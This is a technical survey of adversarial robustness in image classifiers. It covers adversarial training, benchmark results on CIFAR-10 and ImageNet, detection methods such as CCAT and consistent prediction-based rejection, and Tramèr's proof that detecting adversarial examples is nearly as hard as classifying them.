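Adversarial training normally uses the same ε for every original, which suits some originals better than others. If an original lies much further than ε from the boundary, the network already classifies the perturbed input confidently, and little loss remains to push the boundary further. If an original lies much closer than ε, the worst perturbed input is deep inside the wrong class, and lowering the loss there doesn't necessarily move the nearest part of the boundary.

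*MMA Training* (2018) defines an original's *margin* as its minimal distance to the decision boundary. When the perturbation size ε is smaller than the margin, adversarial training maximises a lower bound on the margin, so the margin has to grow with it. When ε is larger, it maximises an upper bound, which can rise while the margin stays the same.

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training therefore replaces the fixed ε with each original's margin. It looks for the shortest successful perturbation and trains the network on the perturbed input. In the linear example, the nearest boundary point to (3, 4) is (0.6, 0.8), where the score is zero. If a training update changes the constant in the formula from −5 to −4, the score there rises to 1. That point is now on the correct side, and the minimal distance of (3, 4) has grown from 20/5 = 4 to 21/5 = 4.2. The next round of training uses the new boundary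 point.

Originals with small margins matter most for the attacks in the previous section, because an attacker who can choose the original will choose one of them.

MMA has not done well in public rankings. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists the MMA network at 41.44% robust accuracy for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 44.04% for the network from Madry and colleagues. The MMA network is much smaller, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the method. A ranking at a single ε also does not measure distance gained beyond that ε.

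### How far the distance has grown

The table shows CIFAR-10 results from RobustBench as of April 2026. The usual test lets an attack change every pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 0.03.

| Network | Accuracy on unmodified images | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| A 2024 defence with the same type and size of network | 85.31% | 57.09% |
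| Best in the ranking, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

For almost three quarters of the test images, nobody has found an adversarial point within 8/255 of the original on the best network, whereas attacks on the undefended network find one for every image. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the best network, from Bartoldson and colleagues, first in June 2026. As recently as 2021, Pang, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* that the best networks struggled to exceed 67%.

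The third row suggests that better training methods produced part of the gain, since robust accuracy rose by 13 points without a larger network. Much of the rest probably came from scale. The leading network has 94 layers and trained on 300 million extra synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 real ones.

The MeanSparse entry appears to do better by taking the leading network after training and adding an operation that removes small variations in its internal features. Its robust accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks. But the added operation gives poor gradients, which attackers can get around by using a smooth substitute for it when they compute the gradient. This adaptive attack lowers robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. A different MeanSparse network drops from 72.08% to 68.94%. This is why *RobustBench* asks outside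 researchers to contribute adaptive attacks to the ranking.

Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the best robust accuracy on ImageNet is 62.12% at 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget. That network classifies 78.80% of unmodified images correctly. It also uses MeanSparse, and its robust accuracy was measured only with AutoAttack, so an adaptive attack might lower it by a few points, as on CIFAR-10. The 30 ImageNet defences Bunzel compared had an average robust accuracy of 46.69%.

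These results establish the first step of the argument for perturbations up to the tested size, with some loss of ordinary accuracy. Attacks that use larger perturbations can still succeed. Stutz and colleagues suggest that adversarial training overfits to the ε used in training, so that adversarial points often lie just beyond it. The defender needs another way to stop these larger perturbations, which is the role of detection.

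### Larger changes shift the statistics

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, give a general reason to expect adversarial points to be detectable. A classifier learns from a sample of legitimate inputs. They argue that if adversarial points came from the same distribution as that sample, the classifier would label them correctly, so they must come from a different one. A statistical test can then tell the two distributions apart, given enough adversarial points. The argument doesn't establish how large the difference is or how many inputs a test needs to find it. Its premise is also too strong, because classifiers mislabel some ordinary inputs.

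Grosse and colleagues measured the difference with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). Any function that assigns a number to each image has an average over each of two sets of images. The MMD is the largest difference between the two averages across a chosen family of such functions. They used a family of smooth functions and compared sets of 1,000 MNIST images with the training data.

| Change to the images | MMD from training data |
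|---|---|
| None | 0.105 |
| Fast gradient sign attack, ε = 0.07 | 0.281 |
| Fast gradient sign attack, ε = 0.275 | 0.603 |
| Attack on a linear classifier, ε = 0.25 | 0.524 |
| Saliency-map attack, about 20 pixels changed | 0.14 |
| Attack on a decision tree, about 1 pixel changed | 0.10 |
| Mirror image, no attack | 0.306 |

The two fast-gradient rows support the second step most directly, because they use the same attack and the MMD more than doubles when the perturbation is about four times larger. The number of images needed to detect an attack mostly follows the same pattern. A test based on the MMD needed 10 images to reliably detect the attack on the linear classifier, 50 for the stronger fast-gradient attack, and 100 for the saliency-map attack, which picks the most influential pixels one at a time. It never reliably detected the decision-tree attack, even with 500 images.

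The last two attacks in the table show that the evidence an attack leaves depends on more than the size of its perturbation. Changing 20 pixels from black to white has an ℓ2 size of √20, or about 4.5, while changing all 784 pixels by 0.07 has an ℓ2 size of only about 2. The first perturbation can be more than twice as large under ℓ2 and still leave less evidence. Mirroring the images is not an attack, but it moves the statistics about as far as the weaker fast-gradient attack does, because the MMD measures how unusual a set of images is, whether or not they are harmful.

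The test also applies only to whole sets, so it cannot pick out the adversarial image in a batch. Grosse and colleagues therefore added a class for adversarial inputs to the classifier. They also tried mixtures of adversarial and legitimate images, which made the test less reliable, and combinations of several attacks. But none of their attackers optimised a perturbation to keep the MMD low, so the measurements give little evidence about an adaptive attacker. They concede in a footnote that later attacks based on optimisation defeat the approach, though these attacks need more computation.

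### Confidence that fades with distance

Grosse and colleagues looked for evidence that attacks leave by accident, whereas Stutz and colleagues trained a network to produce such evidence. Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), teaches the network to become less confident as an input moves away from the original in an adversarial direction. A detector can then reject inputs that the network classifies with low confidence.

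Standard adversarial training tells the network to give a perturbed image its correct label with full confidence. CCAT mixes the correct label with a uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K:

target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · (uniform distribution), where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ.

For an unmodified image, λ is 1 and the target is just the correct label. When the perturbation reaches size ε, λ is 0 and the target is uniform. The exponent ρ sets how quickly the label fades. Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10, which makes the fall very steep. With ten classes, the targets are:

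| Size of perturbation | λ | Target probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% of ε | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 10% of ε | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 20% of ε | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 50% of ε | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| ε or more | 0 | 0.10 |

CCAT also changes the attack used in training. A low-confidence error no longer helps the attacker, because the detector would reject it, so CCAT trains on the perturbation that gives the highest confidence to any wrong class. Half of each batch consists of unmodified images, so the network still learns to classify those with high confidence.

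CCAT never trains on perturbations larger than ε, so whether confidence stays low beyond ε depends on how the network extrapolates. An uncertain prediction can reasonably extend in every direction until it comes close to real examples of another class, whereas a confident "2" cannot, because at some point the image becomes a "7". The steep fall in target confidence helps, because the target is already almost flat for some distance before the perturbation reaches ε, and nothing in the training pushes confidence back up beyond that point. Stutz and colleagues checked this along a straight line between an MNIST "2" and a "7". CCAT's confidence quickly dropped between the two digits, while a network with standard adversarial training stayed confident throughout.

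They also give a small example in which the fading label avoids a conflict. Suppose the only possible inputs are 0 and ε, with different labels, and 70% of inputs are 0. Because each input is within ε of the other, standard adversarial training pushes the classifier towards both labels at both inputs. The classifier then predicts the more common label for both, and gets 30% of unmodified inputs wrong. Under CCAT, a perturbation of size ε has a uniform target, which doesn't favour either label. The unmodified inputs therefore determine the predictions, and the classifier gets both right.

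Stutz and colleagues use the network as a detector by rejecting every input whose highest class probability is below a threshold. They chose the threshold on held-out images so that it rejects at most 1% of the unmodified images that the network classifies correctly. On SVHN the threshold was about 0.6. They then took the images that have at least one perturbed version the detector accepts, and measured the share for which an attacker could find an accepted version that the network misclassifies.

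They ran up to seven adaptive attacks for each norm, with many restarts, and kept the most confident error for each image. Most of the attacks maximised the confidence of a wrong class. On SVHN, the best single run broke CCAT on 23.6% of images, while all the runs together broke it on 39.1%. For standard adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. A defence that needs so many attempts to break may be stronger, or its gradients may just be harder to follow, in which case a better attack would break it on more images.

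### Later tests of the fading label

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) retested CCAT with a larger set of adaptive attacks in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, and the better attacks did cause more errors. The table gives the error rates from both studies, with rejection allowed for both training methods. Lower is better for the defender.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Adversarial training, Stutz and colleagues | CCAT, Stutz and colleagues | Adversarial training, Chen and colleagues | CCAT, Chen and colleagues |
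|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.7% | 7.4% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 100% | 11.9% | 100% | 24.5% |
| SVHN, about 0.03 | 56.0% | 39.1% | 53.9% | 54.7% |
| SVHN, about 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10, about 0.03 | 62.7% | 68.4% | 50.0% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10, about 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% | 89.5% | 91.2% |

The smaller budget for each dataset is the one used in training. The studies differ in several details, so small differences between their results mean little. Chen and colleagues, for example, count mistakes on unmodified images as errors and, on SVHN and CIFAR-10, let the detector reject 5% of correctly classified unmodified images.

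The rows with larger budgets matter most because they test whether moving adversarial points further from the original makes them easier to detect. It does on MNIST, where standard adversarial training fails completely at a budget of 0.4, while CCAT still stops attacks on about three quarters of the images in the harsher test. On SVHN, the large advantage that Stutz and colleagues measured disappears under the stronger attacks, and on CIFAR-10 there was hardly any advantage to begin with. Carlini and Wagner's warning against judging a defence on MNIST alone applies here too.

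CCAT looked better against attacks in norms it hadn't trained on. For ℓ2 perturbations of size 2 on CIFAR-10, Stutz and colleagues measured an error rate of 52.2% for CCAT and 98.4% for standard adversarial training. Chen and colleagues tested only ℓ∞ attacks, so their results don't directly contradict this. Given what happened on SVHN, though, I would not put much weight on this result without a stronger test.

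Pang and colleagues also tested CCAT, using attacks designed only to fool the classifier, not the detector. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CCAT correctly classified 51.68% of the inputs it accepted under PGD, but only 34.21% under an attack that used several target classes. The same change of attack lowered the figure for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, only from 57.62% to 53.69%. So CCAT looked strong against PGD partly because PGD was the wrong attack to use on it.

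### Rejecting large perturbations and keeping small ones

The steep fall in CCAT's target labels causes another problem. A perturbation of 10% of ε already has a target below one half, so the detector may reject images that have barely changed. Chen and colleagues found that for 99.3% of MNIST test images, CCAT rejected at least one perturbation of size 0.02 or less. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a system could use this to make it refuse almost any input. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and needs a human to step in.

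Most earlier measures of detection treat the rejection of any perturbed input as a success, however small the perturbation. Chen and colleagues instead give rejection a cost that depends on the size r of the perturbation. Rejecting an unmodified input costs 1, as much as a wrong label, and the cost never rises as r grows. They use two kinds of cost:

- A step cost is 1 up to a chosen fraction α₀ of the budget ε, and 0 beyond it.
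- A ramp cost is (1 − r/ε)^t, which falls gradually from 1 to 0. A larger t makes it fall faster.

The *total robust loss* is the average, over all images, of the largest loss an attacker can cause on each one. An accepted error has a loss of 1, and the loss for a rejection depends on the size of the perturbation. When rejections had a loss of 1 within the first 5% of the perturbation budget and 0 beyond it, CCAT's total robust loss on CIFAR-10 was 1.000. For every test image, either a change of at most 0.4/255 per pixel value was enough to cause a rejection, or some perturbation within the full budget caused an accepted error.

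Their own detector rejects every input within a fixed distance of the decision boundary and accepts the rest. In the linear example, suppose it rejects inputs less than 1 from the boundary, which are those with scores between −5 and 5. The original at (3, 4) is 4 from the boundary. After any perturbation of size 3 or less, it is still at least 1 from the boundary on the correct side, so the detector accepts it with the right label. The nearest misclassified point that the detector accepts is (0, 0), at a distance of 5 from the original. With a perturbation larger than 3 but smaller than 5, an attacker can cause a rejection but cannot get a misclassified point accepted.

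The same reasoning holds for a curved boundary. A straight line from the original to an accepted adversarial point must cover at least the minimal distance to the boundary, and then at least the width of the rejected band. The detector therefore adds the band's full width to the distance an attacker must cover, and it does so without access to the original.

Chen and colleagues prove a general version for two classes. Let δ be the width of the band as a fraction of ε, and let α be the fraction of the budget within which a rejection counts as an error. Then the error rate with the detector at budget ε is at most the error rate of the plain classifier at budget

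ε′ = max{ (α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε }.

In the example, ε = 5, δ = 0.2 and α = 0.6, which gives ε′ = max{4, 4} = 4, the original's minimal distance. A wider band increases the first term and reduces the second, so the defender stops larger attacks but also rejects smaller perturbations. If rejecting an input counts as an error only when the input is unmodified, then α = 0 and the best choice is δ = ½. A classifier that withstands perturbations up to ε/2 can then be turned into one that either correctly classifies or rejects every input perturbed by up to ε.

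This is the best argument I know of that training and detection support each other. When training leaves legitimate inputs further from the boundary, the detector can reject a wider band around the boundary without rejecting those inputs. An attacker must then change an input more to reach the boundary, and also go further past it to escape detection.

In practice, nobody can compute the distance to a network's decision boundary exactly, so the method, called consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), runs PGD on each submitted input within a small radius and rejects the input if the label changes. PGD can miss a nearby boundary, so the guarantee doesn't fully hold.

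Chen and colleagues therefore designed adaptive attacks on both parts of the defence. Some attacks search for small perturbations that cause a rejection. Others search for a point that the classifier mislabels with high confidence both before and after the detector's own PGD run, so that the point passes the check. For each image, the researchers kept the most successful attack.

The gains depended heavily on how large a radius the dataset allowed. On MNIST, a radius of 0.1 rejected about 1% of correctly classified images. Adding it to a network trained at 0.3 should give protection up to about 0.4, and at 0.4 the loss did fall, from 1.000 with rejection by confidence to 0.096 with CPR. On CIFAR-10, legitimate images lie much closer to the boundary, so even with 5% of correctly classified images rejected, the radius was only 0.0055, or about 1.4/255. The loss fell from 0.500 to 0.433 at 8/255,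 and from 0.895 to 0.829 at 16/255. This is a real improvement against adaptive attackers, but they still succeed on more than four fifths of the images at 16/255.

CPR did worse than TRADES with confidence-based rejection in one MNIST test, with a loss of 0.133 compared with 0.075. The test used a slowly falling ramp cost, which penalised rejecting fairly large perturbations. The network could label many of these perturbed digits correctly, so rejecting them was unnecessary.

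### Combining two measures of confidence

Pang and colleagues want to reject an input only if the network misclassifies it. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks classify more than half of perturbed inputs correctly, so a detector that rejects every perturbed input discards many correct answers.

Detecting wrong predictions would be easy if the detector knew the correct label. *True confidence* is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, whichever class it predicts, while ordinary confidence is the probability of the predicted class. Suppose the detector accepts only inputs with ordinary confidence above ½. If the prediction is right, the two measures are equal, so true confidence is also above ½. If the prediction is wrong, less than ½ is left for all the other classes, including the correct one, so true confidence is below ½. The two measures together therefore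 separate right predictions from wrong ones perfectly, even though an attacker can make ordinary confidence as high as he likes.

The correct label isn't available during detection, so Pang and colleagues train a small additional network to estimate true confidence. It outputs a factor A between 0 and 1, and the detector multiplies ordinary confidence by A to get *rectified confidence*. Ideally, A is 1 when the prediction is correct, and otherwise equals the probability of the correct class divided by that of the predicted class.

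The separation provably holds despite some error in A. If A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value, the detector can first require ordinary confidence above 1/(2 − ξ) and then rectified confidence above ½. For ξ = 0.2, the first threshold is 1/1.8, or about 0.56. A correct prediction has A of at least 0.9, so its rectified confidence exceeds 0.9/1.8, or ½. If a wrong prediction has confidence 0.6, the correct class has at most 0.4, so the ideal factor is at most 0.67 and A is at most 0.77. Rectified confidence is then at most 0.46, and the detector rejects the prediction.

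Despite the proof, an adaptive attacker can still look for inputs on which A is badly wrong. The defender can't check whether an input is one of these, because measuring the error requires the correct label. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that only some inputs meet the condition. In one of their tests, about half of the adversarial points did.

Rectified confidence gave only small measured gains over ordinary confidence. Under a normal PGD attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a network with standard adversarial training classified 57.30% of accepted inputs correctly when it rejected by ordinary confidence and 58.21% when it rejected by rectified confidence. At 16/255, the figures were 34.77% and 35.32%. The gain therefore fell from 0.91 to 0.55 percentage points, whereas it should have grown if larger perturbations left much more evidence for this detector. In a similar test at 8/255, true confidence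 reached 88.75%, compared with 57.23% for ordinary confidence, so most of the benefit depends on information that the detector doesn't have.

Pang and colleagues then tried five adaptive attacks that targeted the classifier and the detector together, and rectified confidence still outperformed the other methods. They also used Carlini and Wagner's attack to measure how much larger a perturbation must be to evade the detector too. On CIFAR-10, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that fooled the classifier alone was 0.87, while the smallest that also evaded the detector was 3.28, almost four times as large. The ℓ∞ distance grew about 2.6 times. Two other detectors on adversarially trained networks roughly tripled the ℓ2 distance.

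Pang and colleagues' result is the most direct support for this argument, since an adaptive attacker needed much larger perturbations to evade their trained network and detector together. But they counted an evasion as successful only if the detector's score was above the median for the training images. A defender who used that threshold would reject about half of all legitimate images. At a threshold that rejects 5% of them, an attacker would need a smaller perturbation, and they don't report how much smaller.

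## The case that detecting adversarial points is nearly as hard as classifying them

At the right width, the rejected band that Chen and colleagues put around the decision boundary doubles the perturbation size that a defender can handle. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, had already proved this, and also that no detector can handle perturbations more than twice as large as some classifier could handle alone. Ignoring computing time, a detector that handles perturbations of size ε is therefore as hard to build as a classifier that handles perturbations of size ε/2. A detection result that looks modest may imply a classifier more robust than any known, which is a reason to doubt the result.

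### Counting errors when the defence can reject

Robust accuracy needs a new definition once a defence can reject inputs. Tramèr counts a defence as robust at ε on an original x with label y if two conditions hold:

- The defence accepts x and labels it y.
- For every input within ε of x, the defence either rejects the input or labels it y.

The share of originals that meet both conditions is the *robust accuracy with detection* at ε. The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. Under the second, rejecting a perturbed input never counts as an error.

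Older work on classifiers with a reject option penalizes rejection differently. In *ATRO* (2020), for example, the penalty for rejecting any input is a fixed amount between 0 and ½, while the penalty for a wrong label is 1. If rejection carried no penalty, the classifier could avoid all penalties by rejecting every input. With two classes and a rejection penalty of ½ or more, guessing at random would do at least as well as rejecting, because its expected penalty is ½.

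### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr turns a detector into a classifier that labels any submitted input z in three steps:

1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts z, output its label.
2. If it rejects z, search for an input z′ within ε/2 of z that the detector accepts, and output the label of z′.
3. If no such input exists, output a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust on x at ε, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to reach z. If the detector accepts z, the label is correct, because z is within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search in step 2 cannot come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The search may return some other point z′, but by the triangle inequality

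d(x, z′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, z′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The detector correctly labels every point it accepts within ε of x, so its label for z′ is correct. The classifier can therefore return that label without access to x.

The same argument applies to every original on which the detector is robust, so the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the detector's robust accuracy with detection at ε. Accuracy on unmodified inputs doesn't fall, because the classifier returns the detector's label whenever the detector accepts the input.

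Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two bits of 000, the receiver can detect the error because the result is not a valid message. To correct the error, the receiver picks the nearest valid message. This works after one flip, since 100 is closest to 000, but fails after two, since 110 is closest to 111. The code can therefore detect up to two errors but correct only one. In the analogy, an original is a valid message, a perturbation is noise, and step 2 is the correction.

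### From a classifier to a detector

The converse builds a detector from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector labels the submitted input z with that classifier, then searches for an input within ε/2 of z that gets a different label, and rejects z if it finds one.

If the classifier is robust on x, every input within ε/2 of x has the correct label, so the detector accepts x. The detector also rejects every z within ε of x that the classifier mislabels. If it accepted such a z, every input within ε/2 of z would have the same wrong label as z. But the midpoint between x and z is within ε/2 of both, so it would have both the correct label and the wrong one, which is impossible.

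This is Chen and colleagues' detector with a band of width ε/2. They later proved that their bound is tight, meaning that for some data no other rejection rule does better.

In the converse, the detector rejects every original closer than ε/2 to the boundary, so its accuracy on unmodified inputs drops to the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. Applied to the leading CIFAR-10 network in the RobustBench ranking, the converse would give a detector for perturbations of up to 16/255, but accuracy on unmodified images would fall from about 94% to about 74%. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) found this kind of trade-off in two-class problems, whichever region the defender chooses to reject.

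### Two classes on a line

Suppose each input is a single number. All legitimate inputs of one class are at +1, those of the other are at −1, and the classifier's boundary is at 0. An attacker who starts at +1 has to move just past 0, a distance of 1. Shifting the boundary wouldn't help, because it would make one class harder to attack and the other easier.

Adding a detector that rejects every input closer than r to the boundary forces the attacker to move 1 + r, because the nearest accepted point with the wrong label is −r. This distance is 1.9 when r = 0.9 and approaches 2 as r approaches 1. The defender can't push it past 2, because the detector has to accept the other class's own examples at −1, and an attacker who moves that far is submitting an ordinary member of that class.

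The case r = 0.9 also illustrates both proofs. The detector is robust at ε = 1.8, because an attacker with that budget can move +1 only as far as −0.8, which the detector rejects. The classifier built from it should then withstand moves of 0.9. If the attacker moves from +1 to 0.1, the detector rejects 0.1, and the classifier searches from −0.8 to 1.0. The only accepted points in that range lie between 0.9 and 1.0, and all have the correct label. Conversely, a classifier with its boundary at 0 is robust at 0.9, and rejecting everything within 0.9 of the boundary recovers the detector.

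An attacker must move the input by 1 + r to cause an accepted error, but only by about 1 − r to cause a rejection, so increasing r makes accepted errors harder to cause and rejections easier. At r = 0.9, moving the input by slightly more than 0.1 is enough to make the system reject it. Only a defender who can tolerate such rejections gets the full factor of two.

### Why a slow classifier would still be a surprise

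Step 2 of the first construction searches a whole region for an accepted input. For a neural network, this search is a non-convex problem that nobody can solve efficiently, so the classifier has little practical use. Whether its existence would be surprising depends on whether extra computation can make a classifier more robust.

Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to use extra computation to make classifiers more robust, and that the bottleneck seems to be data. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so its failures come from new images. The classifier constructed from a detector uses no data beyond what the detector's designers used, and it does all its extra computation when labelling an input. If a detector implies a classifier far better than any known one, Tramèr thinks it is more likely that the detection result is wrong than that its designers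 made a breakthrough in classification without noticing.

The premise has weakened a little since 2022. Much of the later progress on CIFAR-10 probably came from larger networks and synthetic training images, which require more computation rather than new photographs. But that computation was used for training, so the progress doesn't show that a slow search when classifying an image would help.

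The reduction also extends impossibility results from classifiers to detectors. If no classifier for a given problem can achieve both a certain ordinary accuracy and a certain robust accuracy at ε, then no detector can achieve the same two accuracies with robustness measured at 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2 here, but its theorem gives 2ε.) Results that show only that a robust classifier would take too long to find don't carry over, because the classifier the reduction constructs may be slow.

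### Fourteen detectors and the classifiers they imply

Tramèr applied the reduction to 14 published detectors. Many of their papers gave a false positive rate, a rate of missed attacks and an ordinary error rate, which add up to an upper limit on the robust error with detection. For example, under ℓ2 attacks of size 4, a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021) had a false positive rate of at most 20%, missed at most 19% of attacks and had an ordinary error rate of 5%. This amounts to claiming at least 56% robust accuracy with detection. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% robust accuracy at size 2.

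The table lists eight more of the claims, for detectors by Grosse and colleagues (2017), Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), Lee and colleagues (2018), Ma and Liu (2019), and groups led by Li, Miller, Roth and Yu (all 2019).

| Detector | Dataset and norm | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, ℓ∞ | 98% at 0.5 | 94% at 0.25 |
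| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 75% at 2.9 | 30% at 1.45 |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 81% at 20/255 | 59% at 10/255 |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 80% at 26/255 | 44% at 13/255 |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 66% at 8/255 | 79% at 4/255 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 76% at 10/255 | 30% at 5/255 |
| Ma and Liu | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 68% at 2/255 | 55% at 1/255 |
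| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 7% at 26/255 | 5% at 13/255 |

The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best one in the comparison. If Miller and colleagues' result were correct, a slow classifier could withstand ℓ2 perturbations of 1.45 on 75% of images, compared with 30% for the best known classifier. The implied lead is only two percentage points for Yu and colleagues and four for Grosse and colleagues, so Tramèr overstates a few of the results when he describes all 12 as far beyond the state of the art.

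Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, not against an adaptive attacker. Tramèr treats those results as estimates of worst-case performance. That is harsh on a paper that claimed only to catch particular attacks, but a paper that claims only this offers no protection against an attacker who adapts. Stronger attacks later broke several of the 14 detectors. The sample also excludes detectors whose papers reported only one summary score, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all detector papers make implausible claims.

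The claim for Raghuram and colleagues' MNIST detector, at least 74% against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 8.9, fails for the same reason as in the example on a line. An average MNIST image is closer than 8.9 to some image of a different digit, so an attacker allowed perturbations this large can often just submit the other image.

### Certified detectors and classifiers

A certified defence comes with a proof, for each input it counts as robust, that no perturbation within ε succeeds, so testing it with weak attacks can't inflate its score. Tramèr compared a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues (2020) with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021), both for ℓ∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10.

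| Certified detector | Certified classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|
| 37% at 8/255 | 39% at 4/255 |
| 32% at 16/255 | 33% at 8/255 |

These numbers fit the factor of two closely, but they are only two pairs from one detector and one classifier. Tramèr also concedes that the reduction means less here, because extra computation clearly helps with certification. With unlimited time, anyone could certify a robust classifier by checking every point around each input.

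Later work on the same kind of detector shows how much certified accuracy depends on the method of proof. Sheikholeslami and colleagues had added one "abstain" class to the network's outputs. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) added several, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by more than 5% compared with one class. In principle, a network with one abstain class could do just as well, because one more layer could merge the several classes into one. But the method of proof computes the range of values that each part of the network can take, layer by layer, and the ranges get looser with every layer. Using several abstain classes avoids the extra layer.

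The gain depended on spreading adversarial points over the abstain classes. Without a penalty for leaving classes unused, nearly all of the points went to a few classes, and ten abstain classes did worse than one. The deep CIFAR-10 network that Baharlouei and colleagues trained also did poorly on unmodified images, misclassifying 56% of them in a test against PGD at 8/255.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

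The first proof relies on the triangle inequality, which doesn't hold for every way of measuring a perturbation. Tramèr gives the example of adversarial patches, where the attacker changes one connected block of pixels and the perturbation's size is the number of pixels in the block. Combining a small patch in the top left corner with another in the bottom right doesn't produce a single patch of twice the size.

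The converse also needs a midpoint, although Tramèr states it for any metric. The three-bit code is a counterexample. A majority vote withstands one flipped bit, and since the number of flips is always whole, it also withstands 1.5. The converse would then imply that a detector can withstand three flips, but three flips turn 000 into 111, which is a valid message. The same problem can arise for the ℓ0 norm when ε is odd. With the other norms and continuous pixel values, a midpoint always exists.

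The reduction also assumes that the detector is fixed before the attacker acts. A *transductive* defender instead collects a batch of submitted inputs and uses them, without labels, to decide how to respond. *Rejectron*, by Goldwasser and colleagues (2020), is one example. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) describes it as training a classifier on labelled data, then looking for a second one that agrees with the first on that data but disagrees on many submitted inputs. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search on the rest.

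Rejectron has guarantees against arbitrary perturbations, but they have not produced strong image classifiers. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was only 14.5%. The paper's own method combines transduction with Tramèr's converse. It trains a network to give consistent labels around the submitted inputs, then rejects inputs near the network's decision boundary. With a rejection radius of ε/3, the number of training examples needed in theory grows linearly with the complexity of the family of classifiers, while the known bound for rejection alone is exponential. The theory assumes only that some classifier is robust at 2ε/3, but the method may fail to find a suitable one.

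In practice, the defence by Palumbo and colleagues reached 73.9% robust accuracy at 8/255. They checked this against the reduction and found it below the 79% that the best classifier in Tramèr's audit reached at 4/255. Passing the check means only that the result doesn't imply a classifier with record robustness. The defender also trains the final network privately, so the attacker has to work with substitutes. When the attacker could directly target a fixed network with rejection, robust accuracy was much lower, at 63.4% in one of the paper's tables and 45.8% in another.

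*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) proves that detecting an attack and answering correctly despite it are equivalent for classification, under the paper's definitions. It also constructs a generative task, with many acceptable outputs for each input, where a defender can answer correctly but, under cryptographic assumptions, provably cannot detect the attack.

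A later version of that paper, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), proves that, for some generative tasks, a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can beat every defender who publishes a fixed model. Tramèr doubted that this kind of computation would help. But the proof uses tasks designed for the purpose, and it leaves open whether the same is true of image classification.

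### The audit against classifiers of 2026

Robust classifiers have improved since the audit, so some of the twelve claims might look less remarkable now. Few researchers report accuracy at the distances in the table, but robust accuracy can only fall as ε grows, which is enough to check several claims.

Lee and colleagues' detector implies a classifier with 81% accuracy at 10/255, and Li and colleagues' implies one with 80% at 13/255. Either classifier would score at least 80% at 8/255, where the RobustBench leader scores 73.71%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a network that includes random steps, which is still below what either detector implies. That figure may be too high, because it comes from the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found a flaw in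 how that version selects adversarial points, and correcting it lowered the accuracy of some defences by up to 10 points.

On ImageNet, Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector implies a classifier with 76% robust accuracy at 5/255, but the best classifier Bunzel lists reaches only 62.12% at the easier distance of 4/255. The CIFAR-10 comparison also favors the detectors, because the leading network trained on extra synthetic images, whereas the reduction would produce a classifier from the detector's own training data.

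Other detection claims may no longer imply classifiers more robust than existing ones. Ma and Liu's ImageNet detector implies a classifier with 68% accuracy under perturbations of 1/255. The best network in Bunzel's list must score between 62.12% and 78.80% at that size, since the second figure is its accuracy on unmodified images. RobustBench results don't settle the case of Miller and colleagues, because the benchmark tests ℓ2 defences at 0.5, much less than the 1.45 in their case.

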